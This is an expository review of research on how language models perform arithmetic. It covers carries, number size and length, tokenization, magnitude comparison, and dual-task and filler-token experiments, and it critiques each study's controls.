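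Among the models with single-digit tokens, only Mistral 7B fits the explanation reasonably well. Its difference of 0.4 points has a margin of error of about 4 points, so an offset of a point or two is possible but can't be confirmed. The small LLaMA2 models did worse with a carry, which is the opposite of what sums of 9 would cause. Some of the problems were subtractions, and Baeumel and colleagues say it is unclear whether limited lookahead affects those. The most direct check would be to sort the original 500 pairs by their tens digits and compare the errors again.

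### Crossing the carry with the column sum

A better experiment would vary the tens sum and the carry from the units separately. Six types of sum are enough to distinguish three of the strategies discussed so far:

| Sum | Tens sum | Carry from the units | Column addition | One-column lookahead | Rounding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 234 + 152 = 386 | 8 | No | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 236 + 157 = 393 | 8 | Yes | 92% | 100% | 92% |
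| 244 + 152 = 396 | 9 | No | 97% | 50% | 79% |
| 246 + 157 = 403 | 9 | Yes | 88% | 50% | 73% |
| 254 + 152 = 406 | 10 | No | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| 256 + 157 = 413 | 10 | Yes | 88% | 100% | 100% |

The figures for column addition use the same invented failure rates as before (1% for adding two digits, 5% for adding a carry), and the figures for the rounding rule use the same standard deviation of 0.05. If a model follows one of these strategies closely, a hundred sums of each type should be enough to identify which one. More sums would be needed if the model mixes strategies.

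The experimenter can also keep the tens sum at 9 and vary only the units. In 246 + 154, the units sum to 10, and in 249 + 159 they sum to 18. One-column lookahead predicts 50% accuracy on both. The rounding rule predicts 50% on the first and 95% on the second, because 1.08 is further above the cut-off than 1.00.

### Carries in multiplication

Bolton and colleagues compared multiplications with no carries, with carries in one or two columns, and with carries in more than two. Accuracy fell as the number of carries rose, except in three-digit by four-digit problems, where too few had no carry. But a multiplication without carries needs small digits. For example, 12 × 13 has no carries, while 47 × 36 has several. Digit size may therefore partly explain the difference, as with the additions that Klein and colleagues gave to people.

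### Chains of carries and written working

Dalton's November 2026 study of Olmo 3 is mainly about written reasoning, but Dalton also compared sums with different patterns of carries. The accuracy figures for these patterns combine direct answers with answers given after written working, so they do not measure mental arithmetic.

Dalton used 128 additions each for two, four and six digits. Half were random sums, balanced by the number of carries. The rest were split equally among sums with no carry, sums with one isolated carry, sums in which a carry runs through every column, and "distractors", in which some digits suggest a carry but there is no long chain. The models did best on the full chains, with 96.8% to 100% right, and worst on the distractors, with 65.6% to 73.8%.

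The full chains resemble each other, and some may also be familiar from training. Dalton found only one of the experiment's four-digit problems in the models' public post-training data, and it was 9999 + 1 = 10000. The low scores on distractors would fit the findings of Baeumel and colleagues if many distractors contained columns that sum to 9 and receive no carry. Sorting the distractors by column sum would show whether this is the case.

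Longer numbers are safer for studying carries, because a model could have memorised many two-digit sums, including pairs like 36 + 59 and 32 + 63. The search of the training data found 76 of the experiment's 98 different two-digit equations, compared with one of 98 four-digit equations and none of the six-digit ones.

In another condition, Dalton asked the models to write the answer with the units first. If looking ahead is the main difficulty, this should help, because each carry is then available before the model needs it. But accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.9% after the full training and from 81.6% to 22.7% after the first stage. The two conditions used different sums, but that alone is unlikely to explain such large drops. The unfamiliar format probably hurt accuracy more than the easier order helped. Asking for reversed answers is therefore a poor test of lookahead in a model that has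 not practised writing them.

To study the written working, Dalton had a fully trained model write out its reasoning for 51 four-digit sums, then blocked its attention to selected statements as it continued. Blocking only the statement that used a carry was not much more disruptive than blocking a random one. Blocking both that statement and the earlier one that worked out the carry was significantly more disruptive than blocking two random statements. The model can probably recover a carry from the earlier statement if the later one is blocked.

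Dalton's attempts to change the carry inside the model also took place during written reasoning, and they largely failed. The test was stricter than the one Baeumel and colleagues used, because the whole answer had to change exactly as a different carry would require. The most successful method achieved this in only 12.5% of 64 test pairs. Baeumel and colleagues measured only the probability of the first digit, so their larger effect does not show that they found a more complete carrying mechanism.

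## Varying the size and length of the numbers

Psychologists disagree about what causes the problem-size effect in people. For a language model, larger numbers usually also have more digits, take up more tokens and appear less often in the training text. If a model does worse on 4,716 + 3,253 than on 47 + 32, the cause could be the numbers' magnitude or any of these other differences.

### Separating the four meanings of size

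An experimenter can change each of them while holding most of the others fixed:

| What changes | Example | What stays the same | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 126 + 231 and 621 + 132 | Digits, column sums, length, tokens per number | Frequency |
| Number of digits | 47 + 32 and 047 + 032 | Magnitude | Tokens in some models, familiarity of the format |
| Tokens | 1234567 and 1,234,567 | Magnitude, digits | The commas themselves |
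| Frequency | 512 + 143 and 521 + 134 | Answer, column sums, length, tokens per number | A slight difference in magnitude |

In the magnitude pair, the second problem reverses the digits of both numbers in the first, so its digits are no larger. The column sums are 3, 5 and 7 in one problem and 7, 5 and 3 in the other, so neither has a carry.

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) uses leading zeros to separate the length of numbers from their magnitude. It tests very small models on two-digit sums in the format used in training, sums over the same range of values padded with zeros to three digits, and sums that require three digits. If the zeros alone lower accuracy, the cause is the format and not the size of the numbers.

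Whether a longer number takes more tokens depends on the model. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. *IGC* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B divides longer numbers into groups of three from the left, so a number with four, five or six digits takes two tokens in that model. If accuracy depends on the number of tokens, it should drop suddenly at four, seven and ten digits and stay level in between, but if it depends on the number of digits, it should fall with each added digit.

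Frequency is the hardest of the four to separate from magnitude. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in half a million web documents. The frequency of a number n was roughly proportional to n^(−0.77), so 10 should appear about five and a half times as often as 90. Some numbers depart from this curve, and experimenters can use them to help separate frequency from magnitude. For example, 512 is a power of two and probably appears in text much more often than 521, but experimenters have to check this by counting.

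*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) measures the effect of frequency by a "performance gap":

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

For multiplication, one study counts how often a number such as 23 appears in the training text and averages the model's accuracy over all problems that begin with 23. The most frequent numbers are also mostly small, so unless frequent and rare numbers are matched for magnitude and length, the gap in accuracy between them may partly reflect the difficulty of calculating with larger numbers.

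### Additions of up to 100 digits

The most extensive test of length is *AI-rithmetic*, a study by Google researchers from February 2026. They generated 100 pairs of random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for each sum with the instruction "Write just the answer". This made 10,000 additions for each of seven systems: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code execution, and Gemma 3 27B.

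As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every system except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually ran a short Python program to do the addition. It still made some errors, when it failed to run a program or miscopied the result. Most of the other systems already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

The decline was uneven, and some models did better on certain lengths than on shorter ones. With only 100 problems per length, much of this unevenness could be chance. A pattern that repeats across many lengths is less likely to be chance. GPT-5 showed such a pattern, which the section on tokens below explains.

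These results only partly measure mental arithmetic, because a reasoning model such as GPT-5 can still write hidden reasoning tokens first despite the instruction, and the scoring accepted a correct sum anywhere in the reply.

The researchers sorted the wrong answers mainly into two types. In a **misalignment error**, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. Shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

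A **close carry error** is a wrong carry from a column whose sum, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10. If the sum is 9, the model carries a 1 when it should not, as in answering 99 instead of 89 to 36 + 53. If the sum is 10, the model fails to carry, as in answering 80 instead of 90 to 36 + 54. For 36 + 59, an answer of 85 does not count because the units sum to 15, but an answer of 195 does, because the tens sum to 9 with the incoming carry and the model has carried a 1 into the hundreds.

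Together, the two types account for most of each model's errors:

| Model | Share of errors that are misalignment or close carry | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Across all models, 9,347 wrong answers fitted only the close carry pattern, 8,081 fitted only the misalignment pattern, and 543 fitted both. Some models also produced "runaway" answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct answer and sometimes thousands of digits long.

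The close carry share is far higher than expected by chance. If a model dropped carries in random columns, only about 19% of the dropped carries would come from a column that sums to exactly 10. However, the classification uses only the first wrong digit from the left, so it can miss other errors in the answer.

### A fixed chance of error at each close carry

If a model fails at each close carry with the same probability, p, and never anywhere else, as *AI-rithmetic* assumes, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability

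(1 − p)ⁿ

To apply this, we need to know how common close carries are. If there is no incoming carry, the two digits in a column must themselves add up to 9 or 10. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits sum to 9 and nine sum to 10, which makes 19%. If there is an incoming carry, the digits must add up to 8 or 9, and that is 19% again. (The leading column differs slightly, because numbers do not begin with 0.)

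A 20-digit sum therefore has about 20 × 0.19 = 3.8 close carries, or roughly four. If p = 0.02, the model gets such a sum right with probability 0.98⁴, or about 92%. A 100-digit sum has about 19 close carries, so accuracy falls to 0.98¹⁹, or about 68%, even though the model is no worse at any single step.

The formula also predicts where a model's first error will occur. The chance that the model gets exactly i close carries right and then fails is (1 − p)ⁱ × p, so with p = 0.02 it is 2% at the first close carry and 1.7% at the tenth. When the researchers tested this prediction, Gemma 3 27B matched it especially well. Several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, which fits their generally better accuracy on the final digits. The comparison left out sums with other kinds of error, so it does not test the claim that models fail only at close carries.

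Errors on close carries also fit more than one strategy. When two numbers are added, a carry is close if its exact value, as defined by Wen and colleagues, is between 0.9 and 1.1. A noisy estimate is most likely to be rounded the wrong way in this range. The one-column lookahead proposed by Baeumel and colleagues predicts errors on only about half of these cases, those where the digits themselves sum to 9.

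### How tokens divide long numbers

GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the numbers had a length divisible by three. This result pools thousands of sums, so it is much more reliable than comparing any two neighbouring lengths. GPT-5's tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, groups digits in threes from the left. An 18-digit number becomes six three-digit tokens, while a 20-digit number has an extra token with two digits. The researchers suggest that the short token at the end makes misalignment more likely.

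Two other results support a link with tokens. Misalignment errors also rose and fell with a period of three digits in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which group digits in the same way, but not in the models with one token per digit. The most common shift was one token, which is three digits in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one digit in the Gemini and Gemma models.

However, the models with one token per digit made more misalignment errors overall. Grouping digits into longer tokens may help a model line numbers up, if all the groups are the same length.

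Anthropic does not publish Claude's tokenizer the way OpenAI publishes its own, so the researchers inferred how it groups digits from a service that counts the tokens in a prompt. The count for a d-digit number rose as d/3, rounded up. Experimenters can use the same check on other closed models that offer a token count.

A group of digits may cause trouble because it is short or because it starts in the wrong place. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, measures the second problem by comparing a tokenizer's groups with groups of three counted from the right. For 1234567, the ideal division is 1 | 234 | 567, in which every group matches a place value such as thousands. A tokenizer that groups from the left, like GPT-5's, gives 123 | 456 | 7, which shares no boundary with the ideal. For 123456, both methods give 123 | 456. When a number has more than three digits, grouping from the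 left therefore gets every boundary right if the length is a multiple of three and every boundary wrong otherwise.

Commas can distinguish between the two explanations, because 1,234,567 has the right boundaries but still contains a one-digit token. *Tokenization counts* (2024) tested commas on OpenAI's models of the time. Adding commas raised accuracy on additions from 75.6% to 97.8% with eight worked examples in the prompt, and from 68.5% to 95.6% with one. The numbers were the same, so neither their magnitude nor their number of digits can explain the improvement. The position of the boundaries is the most likely cause, but commas also mark place values directly and make long numbers look more familiar. Putting commas in the wrong places, as in 123,456,7, would be a useful control.

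How the answer is tokenized may matter more than how the problem is tokenized. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) describes small models trained from scratch on three-digit additions, with either one token per digit or one per number. The researchers varied the tokenization of the problem and the answer separately, and most of the effect came from the answer. The result concerns how models learn, and these models wrote the units first, so it may not carry over to ordinary chatbots, but it is still a good reason to keep the number of answer tokens equal across conditions. For example, in a model with three-digit tokens, 452 + 531 = 983 needs one output token and 452 + 561 = 1013 needs two.

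### Other results on length

Newer models have replaced all of those in *AI-rithmetic*, and some had perfect scores in sanand0's multiplication test. The error rates for long additions may therefore not be typical of current models, but the types of error are still worth looking for.

The effect of number length depends strongly on the operation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested numbers of up to 15 digits. In multiplication, the leading models gave correct answers more than half the time for numbers of up to eight digits, while smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits. All the models failed to multiply 15-digit numbers, but they could manage long numbers in addition. Adding two 15-digit numbers takes 15 column sums, while long multiplication takes 225 products of digits.

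Even in multiplication, the total number of digits is not a sufficient measure of difficulty. Bolton and colleagues found that the small model Gemma 4 E2B got 11.6% of two-digit by four-digit multiplications right but only 2.6% of three-digit by three-digit ones. Both have six digits in total and products in nearly the same range, and they score the same on the load measure used by Balter and colleagues when no digit is zero. They also need a similar number of single-digit products, eight for two-by-four and nine for three-by-three. The accuracy gap may arise because long multiplication gives three rows to add for three-by-three problems but two for two-by-four, or because two-digit numbers are more familiar.

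Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* that a model applying one rule should never do better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. But in many of the 12 models they tested, accuracy on additions fell at four to six digits and recovered at eight to ten. They attribute this to the models relying on a patchwork of memorised patterns.

Their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B show more of a plateau than a recovery. Accuracy fell from 99.5% on one-digit sums to 79.2% on nine-digit sums, stayed at about 79% up to 13 digits, and then fell to 51.5% at 19. A real recovery would be evidence against a single rule with a constant error rate, but it would not establish memorisation, because uneven accuracy can have other causes. GPT-5's probably comes from the way its tokens divide the numbers.

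When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can also measure the effect of number length by how much text it writes. Dalton found that in the version of Olmo 3 trained for long reasoning, the number of output tokens grew more than proportionally with the number of digits.

### Larger numbers in word problems

Large numbers can also be an unnoticed confound in experiments about something else. GSM-Symbolic took 100 existing school mathematics questions and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It found that models did worse on the new versions and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

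Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the original models. Only eight did significantly differently on the new versions. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the creators had reported. To measure this, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written in digits in a question:

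γ = Σ log₁₀ n

A question containing 5, 12 and 300 has γ = 0.70 + 1.08 + 2.48 = 4.26.

With the original prompt, a higher γ predicted lower accuracy in four of the eight models. In three of those four, and in one other model, the difference between old and new versions was no longer significant once the analysis included γ. When the models instead wrote a Python program to do the calculation, the effect of large numbers disappeared. This suggests that the models could still work out what to calculate but had trouble with the arithmetic.

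Długosz and colleagues did not correct these results for the number of tests. They chose the eight models because those had shown a difference, so the proportion may not hold for other models. The four meanings of size also can't be separated using γ, which is the logarithm of the product of all the numbers in a question. A question with only 60 and 300 has the same γ as one with 5, 12 and 300. γ also doesn't account for carries or for how each model's tokens divide the numbers. The models wrote out their solutions step by step, so the experiment did not measure direct answers.

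### Swapping the numbers and renaming the digits

Yan and colleagues used two further tests that should not change the difficulty of the sum. The first swapped the order of the numbers. A + B and B + A have the same answer, column sums, carries and tokens per number, so a strategy that depends only on column sums should do equally well on both. They gave models 50,000 such pairs, with numbers of up to 20 digits, and counted how often a model got A + B right but B + A wrong. At temperature zero, Qwen2.5-7B did so in 7,442 pairs (14.9%) and Llama 3.1 8B in 13,324 (26.6%). Yan and colleagues conclude that the models do not follow the rules of addition.

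These counts are less striking given the models' overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B got 83% of additions right. If its errors on the two orders were independent, it would get A + B right and B + A wrong in 0.83 × 0.17 = 14.1% of pairs. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 8B, which had an accuracy of 43%, gives 24.6%. One passage of the paper implies that the counts also include pairs where only B + A was right. If so, they are only about half of what independent errors would produce. Either way, a model that applied the correct rule but often made random errors would show as many violations.

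Asking each question several times helps separate random errors from a real effect of order. Yan and colleagues asked each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and only 151 of Qwen2.5-7B's 50,000 pairs (0.3%) met their strictest criterion, which required the same result in all ten samples. A better experiment would compare A + B with a second run of A + B and with B + A. Only the extra disagreement caused by swapping the numbers is evidence that order matters.

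In the second test, Yan and colleagues replaced the ten digits with other symbols, for example writing Y for 7. The rules of addition stay the same, but familiar numbers and stored answers are no longer any help. Accuracy collapsed:

| Model | Ordinary digits | Renamed digits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 0.6% |

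The results show that the models' skill at addition depends heavily on the usual digits, but not that the models recall their answers. Renaming the digits adds work, because the model has to translate every symbol into a digit, add, and translate the answer back. A person who adds in columns would also struggle to do this mentally with a code they had just been given. An experimenter should therefore include a control in which the model only translates the numbers. If it fails at that too, its failure at addition is little evidence of how it adds.

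Training does not easily remove the dependence on particular symbols. After Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on additions with renamed digits, it got 30.7% of those right but none of the sums with ordinary digits. When trained on ordinary digits instead, it got 97.2% of the ordinary sums right but none of those with renamed digits.

### Deciding which number is larger

Psychologists have also studied magnitude without calculation, by asking people which of two numbers is larger. In 1967, Moyer and Landauer found that people answer faster when the numbers are further apart, which is called the distance effect. For example, 1 and 9 are easier to compare than 1 and 2. In the size effect, people are slower with larger numbers at the same distance, so they take longer to compare 8 and 9 than 1 and 2. The ratio effect combines the two, as people get faster when the ratio of the larger number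 to the smaller one increases. The usual explanation is that people represent numbers on a mental number line where large numbers are closer together.

In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) looked for these effects in six early models, including BERT and GPT-2. They measured how similar the models' internal states were for each pair of numbers from 1 to 9, without asking the models to compare the numbers, and assumed that greater similarity corresponds to a longer human response time. On average, a straight line relating similarity to distance had an R² of 0.95. The R² was 0.65 for the size effect and 0.79 for the ratio effect.

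The high fit for distance comes from only eight averaged points, the last of which is the single pair 1 and 9. The test of the size effect has a more serious flaw, because Shah and colleagues averaged all pairs with the same smaller number, whatever their distance. Pairs whose smaller number is 1 are 4.5 apart on average, while the only pair whose smaller number is 8 is 1 apart. A distance effect alone would therefore look like a size effect. The models also performed no task, so the study shows something about how they represent numbers but not how well they compare them.

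Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge, in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), gave GPT-3 a comparison task. They measured its confidence as the probability of the correct answer divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". When they asked about two numbers directly, confidence was close to 1 for every answer, so a ceiling effect hid any difference. They made the task harder by stating the values of x and y before asking whether x was greater or less than y. In this version, confidence rose with the distance between the numbers.

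The statistical test treated 120 wordings of each comparison as independent evidence, although there were only 36 pairs of numbers. GPT-3 showed no distance effect for letters of the alphabet and a reversed one for months, where it was more confident about neighbouring months than distant ones. A general mental line for ordered things would not explain the reversal, which may arise because text mentions neighbouring months together more often.

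Later studies measured accuracy in the task itself. Cacioli preregistered the hypotheses and had models compare quantities written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 75.2% when one quantity was 5% larger to 89.2% when it was three times as large. The ratio between the quantities predicted Llama's accuracy better than the absolute difference did, as it does for people. For Mistral-7B, the absolute difference was the better predictor. Qwen-2.5-7B, which Cacioli added later, behaved like Llama.

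All three models represented large numbers closer together internally, so the similarity that Shah and colleagues measured does not reliably predict behaviour. The prompt format also affects behaviour. Mistral's accuracy at comparing ordinary digits was at chance level in one control, because it favoured one answer position, but over 97% in another part of the study.

The general finding that close numbers are harder to compare has held up well. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports it for seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models comparing measurements with units. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model that had seen 8,192 examples compared three-digit numbers with 97% accuracy when one was half the other, but only 68% when they differed by a fifteenth. When the model had to judge whether the sum of two numbers was greater than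 a third number, its accuracy also fell, from 93% to 62%, as the sum and the third number got closer. These always had the same number of digits, so the model could not rely on length.

A model might find close numbers harder to compare because it places them on a number line, or because it compares their digits from the left. Close numbers more often share their first digit, which forces a model that compares digits to use the second. Testing the pair 398 and 402 against the pair 412 and 438 can distinguish the two strategies. A model using a number line would find 398 and 402 harder, because they are only 4 apart. A model comparing digits would find 412 and 438 harder, because both begin with 4.

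## Adding a second task

Dual-task experiments in people are based on the idea that if two tasks need the same limited resource, doing them together should make at least one slower or less accurate. Researchers have begun to give language models two tasks as well. But this reasoning works only if the resource can run out and both tasks need it at the same time, and either condition may not hold for a transformer.

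### What could run out in a transformer

A transformer that has to repeat "TIGER, RED, JULY" after solving a problem can copy the words from the prompt, because its attention layers can read the internal states from every earlier position. A person has to keep the words in memory while adding, but for the model the second task need not interfere with the calculation. Only results that appear nowhere in the text, such as the carry in 36 + 59 when the model answers directly, resemble the contents of a person's working memory.

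People also find it hard to do two demanding steps at once. A transformer processes all the positions in a prompt in parallel, so in principle it could work on a list of words at the list's positions and a sum at the sum's positions without the two tasks interfering.

However, a model has a fixed number of layers, and its internal state at each position has a fixed size. Attention is also limited, because each position divides it among the earlier positions in shares that add up to 100%. A second task could therefore draw attention away from the first, though this would not necessarily do any harm. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) measured how much attention DeepSeek V3 gives to a question from the position where it answers. In one middle layer, the share fell from 15.8% to between 3% and 4% when they put a row of dots between the question and the answer,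 but the dots made the model more accurate. The dot positions had attended to the question, and the answer position then attended to them.

The two tasks may not overlap in time. The model can finish the second task before it writes the first digit of the sum, or write the sum first and leave the second task until later. If performance does suffer, the model may have mixed up similar items from the two tasks, which could happen even if it had enough capacity for both.

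### Sums mixed into sentences

In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) used arithmetic as the distracting task and measured reading. They adapted a test in which people check sums while memorising words. In their version, the parts of an addition alternate with the words of a sentence, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender x5633". The model has to work out that x5633 is 11 and then answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the bartender blended the cocktail.

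Each of the seven models read the sentences in three conditions: without sums, with sums to ignore, and with sums to solve. Half of the sentences were implausible, like the one about the cocktail. People under load tend to read such a sentence as if it had the plausible meaning. Emura and Sugawara therefore measured how much more accurate the models were on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, and whether solving the sums widened this gap.

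In about four of the six types of sentence, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini did worse when they had to solve the sums than when they ignored them, although o3-mini and o4-mini still got nearly everything right. The other four models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3) generally did worse as soon as the sentence contained sums, and having to solve them made no significant further difference. The jumbled text is enough to explain these four models' results. Without the condition in which the models ignored the sums, all seven would have seemed to run short of some resource.

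Even for the first three models, the second task did more than make them solve sums. The prompt also told them to put the quality of the arithmetic ahead of the question about the sentence, and they had to write out every sum with its answer before answering that question. By then the arithmetic was finished, and a list of numbers separated the sentence from the reply. Misreadings were most common with 30-digit numbers. Emura and Sugawara take this as a sign of heavier load, but 30-digit sums also make the list much longer. A closer control would print the answers to the sums in the prompt and have the model copy them out in the same format.

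GPT-4o got 99% of sums right when the two numbers had five digits each, 92% when they had ten and 77% when they had thirty. Emura and Sugawara did not test it on the same sums without the sentences, so the experiment can't show whether reading also disturbs arithmetic.

### Counting with a second task

In Dai and Fan (2026), *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, the disturbed task is counting, which is at least close to arithmetic. The model receives a string of identical items, such as repeated letter *a*s separated by commas, and has to output the number of items. Its counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time.

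To add a load, Dai and Fan put another task before the string and asked for two numbers, the answer to that task and then the count. One load was a pointer chain, in which the model had to follow links from entry to entry until the end. In two others, the model had to apply a rule to a row or a grid of digits, such as changing every 3 to a 5, and report how many cells then held a certain digit. The two controls, which were of similar length, were a grid with its answer printed in the prompt and a passage with an easy question about it.

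They measured the capacity five times in each condition. The table gives the averages, with the capacity as a share of the model's capacity for counting alone in brackets:

| Second task | Claude Sonnet 5: capacity | Right on second task | Gemini 3.7 Flash: capacity | Right on second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | – | 357 | – |
| Grid with printed answer (control) | 88 (0.93) | 100% | 324 (0.91) | 100% |
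| Reading question (control) | 85 (0.90) | 100% | 367 (1.03) | 100% |
| Pointer chain | 63 (0.67) | 100% | 332 (0.93) | 100% |
| Rule on a row | 87 (0.92) | 91% | 387 (1.08) | 89% |
| Rule on a grid | 84 (0.89) | 65% | 291 (0.81) | 92% |

The pointer chain cut Claude Sonnet 5's capacity by a third, significantly more than the printed grid did (p = 0.001). The grid rule had the largest effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash, but this effect did not differ significantly from the printed grid's (p = 0.24).

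The result for the pointer chain is solid but hard to interpret. Dai and Fan had included the chain as a control, because a model can put each step of it into words, so they had not predicted that it would be the load that mattered. All five measurements with the chain were between 62 and 64 items. Without the chain, Claude Sonnet 5 also lost count once at 63 with the reading question and once at 64 when counting alone. The chain may therefore reliably trigger a failure that sometimes happens anyway, rather than use up part of a shared capacity. Testing chains of different lengths could help to distinguish these explanations. If the two tasks share a capacity, longer chains should lower the count further, whereas a triggered failure might stay at about 63.

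Repeating the measurements also removed a false result. When Dai and Fan measured capacity only once, the row rule seemed to cut it to 0.64 in Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.72 in Claude Sonnet 5. The averages of five measurements were 1.08 and 0.92.

### Silent tasks before word problems

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, put arithmetic on both sides. Their models solved word problems about gaining and losing objects, such as tarts, while doing one of three other tasks: remembering three words, counting how often "the" appears in the prompt, or multiplying 34 by 26 "in your head". Each prompt contained ten word problems, and the model had to answer one of them. The table shows accuracy on 200 prompts per condition:

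| Model | No second task | Three words | Counting "the" | 34 × 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95.5% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.5% | 93.5% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 93.5% | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 96.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 58.5% | 73.0% | 55.0% | 70.0% |

Remembering words made almost no difference to the average score of the five models (88.3% without the task, 88.5% with it), while counting lowered it by 6 points and multiplying lowered it by 3 points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that active processing interferes more than memory does. But the averages combine opposite effects. Llama3.1-8B improved by 14.5 points when it had to remember three words and by 11.5 points when it had to multiply, and these gains are too large to attribute easily to chance. The other four models lost an average of 3.4 points with the words, 6.8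 with the counting and 6.9 with the multiplication.

Comparing words with multiplication is most useful because both tasks add an instruction and one more item to the reply. The three Qwen models scored 4 to 6 points lower with multiplication than with words, but Gemma3-12B did slightly better. So only the Qwen family provides evidence that calculating does more harm than remembering.

The results also don't show that the models did two things at once. The prompt asks for a brief written explanation, then the answer to the word problem, and then the product. A model could start on 34 × 26 only after finishing the word problem. It could also skip the multiplication and write any number, since Gupta and colleagues scored only the word problem. The word-problem answers were also not direct answers, because the models explained their reasoning first.

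### When extra text helps

Llama3.1-8B's improvement is less surprising given a result from another model. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition problems, which it had to answer directly. Accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were placed between the problem and the answer, and by about as much when the prompt repeated the problem several times. Researchers call unrelated text like these numbers filler. The way the prompt described the filler hardly affected accuracy.

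Filler also helps with plain arithmetic, although not in every model. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models 1,000 problems of each kind to answer directly, with and without the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. These are some of their results:

| Model | Five to seven nested operations | With filler | Four-digit multiplication | With filler |
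|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

(GPT-5.5's scores also show a ceiling effect, so a dual-task experiment on a model this strong would need harder problems.)

Part of the explanation is that a model can use the extra positions to calculate. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?". Filler raised its accuracy from 54% to as much as 72%. In related tasks, they could read intermediate results, such as the two numbers in a sum, from the internal states at the filler's positions. They then took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and replaced one question's states at the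 filler positions with those from the other. On average, the other question's answer rose from about the 96th most likely to about the 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs.

This can't be the whole explanation. When Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler tokens from attending to any of the earlier text, Qwen3-235B still did better with filler on one multiplication test. The model could not have been working on the problem at those tokens. Perhaps the filler helped by changing how the model distributes its attention, or by moving the answer to a later position.

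Filler lists of animals, colours or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model wrote at length instead of giving short answers. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the lists had overloaded the model.

A second task also adds text to the prompt, so its measured effect combines the harm from the task with the help or harm from the extra text. If the task itself made Claude Opus 4.5 seven points worse at multiplication but its wording added ten points, as the filler did, the experiment would show a gain of three points and the interference would go unnoticed.

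The best control is the same text with no second task attached, because different kinds of filler have different effects. In Brauer and colleagues' experiment, scrambled filler helped about ten points less than the same filler in its normal order. Filler before the question did not help in their experiments, so an experimenter can avoid most of the problem by putting the second task before the sum.

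### Confounds and their controls

The three dual-task studies and the work on filler suggest the following checks:

| Confound | Control |
|---|---|
| The prompt is longer | Include the same text with nothing to do |
| The reply has an extra part or a new format | Have the model write the same kind of reply, with the second answer printed in the prompt |
| The model neglects one of the tasks | Score both tasks, each alone and together |
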